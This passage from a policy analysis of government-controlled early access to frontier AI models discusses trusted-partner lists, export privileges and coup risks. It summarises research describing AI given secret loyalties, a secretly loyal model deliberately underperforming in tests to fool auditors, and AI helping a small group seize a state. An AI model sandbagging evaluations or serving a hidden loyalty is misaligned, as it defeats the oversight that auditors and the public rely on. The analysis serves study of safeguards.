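Supporters of a government role answer that elected officials are accountable to courts and voters. Courts ruled against the Pentagon on one of its two designations of Anthropic, but they are slow compared with decisions about access. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the designation 23 days after it was formally made, which was fast for a court. The order on Fable lasted 18 days, and Lutnick withdrew it before any court ruled on whether it was lawful. Voters can't punish a government for refusing a company access if they never learn which company it refused or why.

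Disagreement inside the government's own coalition may restrain it more quickly. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that, after the request to OpenAI, Sacks publicly warned against restricting access to America's best models. The restriction on GPT-5.6 ended within two weeks. But disagreement also makes decisions harder to predict, which may make companies more careful to stay on good terms with everyone involved.

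The second claim has the best evidence of the three. The government clearly had leverage over Anthropic and OpenAI in June. There is no public evidence that officials used the choice of trusted partners for political or commercial ends, but the list is secret, so the public would not know if they had.

### "National champions": a privilege for suppliers

In mid-November the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would name more than two dozen American companies as AI "national champions". Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* reports that Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were also expected to be on the list. The companies could get faster export licences, government support for their business abroad and access to federal financing, which would help them sell AI overseas and compete with Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The plan would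 not let anyone use a frontier model earlier or with fewer safeguards.

On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first participants in the American SI ("super intelligence") Exports Program, an existing programme with the same benefits. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that Commerce chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies. Each consortium offers foreign buyers a full package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. Selection brings government support but no guaranteed sales. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Salesforce was chosen and that members get priority export reviews.

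This was probably the plan the Journal had described. The Hindustan Times took its description of the benefits from the Commerce Department's page for the programme. But *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, treats the champions list as a separate plan that had not yet appeared, so the administration may still announce a plan under that name.

Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks lead consortia in the programme and were also launch partners in Glasswing, so some companies have more than one kind of privilege. According to IT之家, Commerce also extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to more countries that week. Priority reviews are more useful when more exports need a licence. Lutnick sent the letter to Anthropic and discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman. He also makes the programme's final designations after consulting other agencies, so a developer that wants one has another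 reason to avoid a dispute with him.

Commerce was nevertheless much more open about exporters than the White House has been about trusted partners. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) publicly invited applications. In July the International Trade Administration (2026) reported receiving 78 applications and said it would judge them by published criteria. Commerce then published the winners. The comparison has limits because an export catalogue is meant to advertise its members, while a list of companies that hold a powerful hacking tool could help attackers choose targets.

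### Exclusive access and the risk of a coup

The third claim concerns AI more capable than the models in these channels. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that such AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They reason that rulers today depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can refuse to carry out orders, and workers can strike. If AI systems could do all these people's work, a leader would no longer need their consent.

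They identify three risk factors. A leader could openly make government and military AI systems obey him personally. Someone could give AI systems a *secret loyalty*, so that they appear to serve an institution while working for that person. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion.

Exclusive access matters because power is partly relative. If everyone had equally good AI, Davidson and colleagues argue, different groups could keep one another in check. They expect access to narrow in two stages:

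1. Fewer projects stay at the frontier, because costs rise, because AI that can do AI research may let the leader pull away, or because a government merges the projects into one.
2. Fewer people inside each project can use its best models. The developer withholds dangerous capabilities from the public and later from most of its own staff, while a chief executive or head of state demands an exemption on grounds of productivity or national security. Once AI does the research, the human researchers no longer need access either.

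The second stage is a warning that a well-meant rule keeping a dangerous model from nearly everyone is safe only if it also applies to the people at the top.

Secrecy makes exclusive access more dangerous because others cannot prepare for a capability they do not know about. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that no rule required developers to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. A secretly loyal model could deliberately underperform in tests, and auditors with weaker AI might not notice. An executive could also have one generation of models build the same loyalty into the next. A military could then end up relying on compromised systems even after testing them carefully.

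A coup might not need many military robots. Davidson and colleagues cite Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 soldiers deposed the president in 1967. Small groups succeed when other forces do not intervene, so an attacker who could hack the robots might only need to disable most of them and take control of a few.

#### How close the channels come

Davidson and colleagues say that all three risk factors require AI much more capable than that of early 2025. Of the capabilities they list, the 2026 channels provide the clearest evidence for cyber offence, but the best results there come from simulated networks without defenders. Most of the routes they describe also require militaries to have widely deployed robots that can replace soldiers, and no military is known to have done so.

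Exclusivity is also limited for now. Several companies have models of similar ability, and in July open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge evidence against their forecast, such as the growing number of groups that train models near the frontier and the falling cost of catching up. But they think the pressures towards concentration are stronger.

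A short head start could become much more dangerous if AI progress speeds up, even if the access rules stay the same. Davidson puts a 40% chance on software improvements alone delivering three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, which would be nine times the usual pace. A 30-day government preview would then be equal to about nine months of progress at today's pace, and the 13-day GPT-5.6 preview would be equal to about four months.

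The existing channels sometimes reduce exclusivity. Before Glasswing, only Anthropic's staff and a few customers could use Mythos Preview, and the project extended access to about 50 organisations with different interests. A preview only for the executive branch does less to spread power, because other institutions are supposed to check the executive. The order doesn't provide for courts or Congress to get the model, or for an independent body to observe how officials use it.

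The Forum post describes a less dramatic danger that could come sooner. If a model can find and exploit flaws by itself, plotters need fewer skilled people to disrupt important systems at a critical moment. They might also pressure or infiltrate the company that decides who has access. A channel with a few administrators could be a valuable target even if they are honest.

#### Why wide release is not an easy answer

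One response to the possible dangers of exclusive access is to give everyone the model, but that includes people who want to cause harm. Suppose one user in a million would attempt a serious attack. The expected number of attackers is then 100 among 100 million users, compared with 0.01 among 10,000 vetted users, even if vetting catches none of them. In cybersecurity, many defenders with the same model may be able to contain those attacks, but biological vulnerabilities can't be patched the way software can.

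Wide release also doesn't reliably prevent coups, because it could enable more people to attempt one as well as to resist one. The Forum post predicts that Mythos-level capabilities will spread quickly and make it easier for small groups outside government to cause political disruption.

Davidson and colleagues propose sharing strong capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has them alone. Accredited access can do this if those who qualify include people able to check the power of the government and the developers. A channel whose members are all customers of one developer and approved by one government would do little to distribute power, even though more people would have the tool.

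They also recommend that developers train models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, have independent groups test those rules, inspect models and training data for secret loyalties, and prevent even senior executives from using versions without safeguards unless they are supervised. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies help it avoid depending on one supplier, provided that no single model ends up running most of its systems.

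Some of these safeguards are hard to reconcile with what the Pentagon demanded in 2026. Davidson and colleagues want government contracts to include limits, while the Pentagon insisted on being allowed all lawful uses. The September appeals ruling also treated training Claude to refuse tasks as a kind of manipulation, so a supplier that trains its model to refuse unlawful orders might lose military business.

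The evidence therefore doesn't show that today's channels make a coup likely. But it is a reason to build checks on whoever decides who gets access before the technology makes those checks urgent, because someone who already had a decisive advantage could block them.

### Remedies and their costs

**Published criteria** mainly reduce the selector's leverage. If a trusted partner has to operate essential infrastructure and meet stated security standards, officials have less room to reward a friend or punish a critic. Publishing the criteria gives up little secrecy, because a government can state what partners must prove without revealing its classified test of a model's hacking ability. Writing the criteria takes time, so Hurel suggests agreeing on a basic set now and leaving formal standards for later. Published criteria do less for organisations that cannot afford to meet them, and a vague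 criterion such as "importance" leaves the selector with almost as much discretion as before.

**A right of appeal** also limits leverage if someone other than the original selector decides the appeal. It barely slows the channel, because the applicant can go without access in the meantime. However, a refusal may rest on secret intelligence. A reviewer with a security clearance could examine the evidence and give the applicant a summary, but the applicant could not fully answer evidence they had not seen. Appeals would also have to be very fast to help in a case like GPT-5.6, where the preview lasted 13 days and an ordinary appeal would have ended long afterward.

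**Time limits** on early access, with extensions only for a stated reason, would keep a head start from becoming permanent. The order doesn't cap how long trusted partners may have a model before the public does. Hurel asks whether the 30 days for the government's own preview is the minimum a security review needs or simply the period the parties could agree on. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent stretch in which developers released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would have an average of two models to examine at once if each review took 30 days, and six if each took 90. A deadline protects developers from delay, but it could also force a model's release before anyone has fixed a serious problem.

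**Having several independent selectors** reduces the leverage of each. Suppose two developers each wrongly refuse 10% of legitimate applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% are refused by both. But malicious applicants also get two chances, so if each developer wrongly admits 1% of them, nearly 2% get in somewhere. The benefit shrinks if both developers use the same identity-verification company or must satisfy the same government office. For Specialized Access, Anthropic already reviews every applicant with the US government, so a second developer that did the same would add little independence.

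**Auditing privileged users** is the most direct answer to the third claim. An auditor would check who used the least restricted models, including officials and the developer's own executives, and what they used them for. According to Axios' sources, the August framework has the government keep detailed logs during its preview. But logs do little to restrain an administration if only that administration can read them. An inspector outside the chain of command or a congressional committee could read them without publishing them. This would still reduce secrecy, because the logs may contain unrepaired flaws and every additional reader could leak them. An auditor who reviews use afterwards need not delay access, but may discover misuse too late.

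**A legislative basis** would give the other remedies legal force. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that stability will have to come from Congress as long as a phone call can change the administration's policy. A law could specify who chooses partners, make deadlines binding and let refused applicants sue. The order leaves open who makes the final choice of partners, its 30-day limit on the government's preview applies only within a voluntary scheme, and it gives applicants no right to sue. The EU's powers to examine models already rest on published law. Legislation is slow, though, and its definitions can go out of date within a few model releases. It could also increase the government's leverage, for example by creating the mandatory licence that the order disclaims.

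A law alone would not stop a leader willing to break it. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They put more trust in limits that no single person can remove, such as contract terms that the technology enforces and oversight by people the leader does not control.
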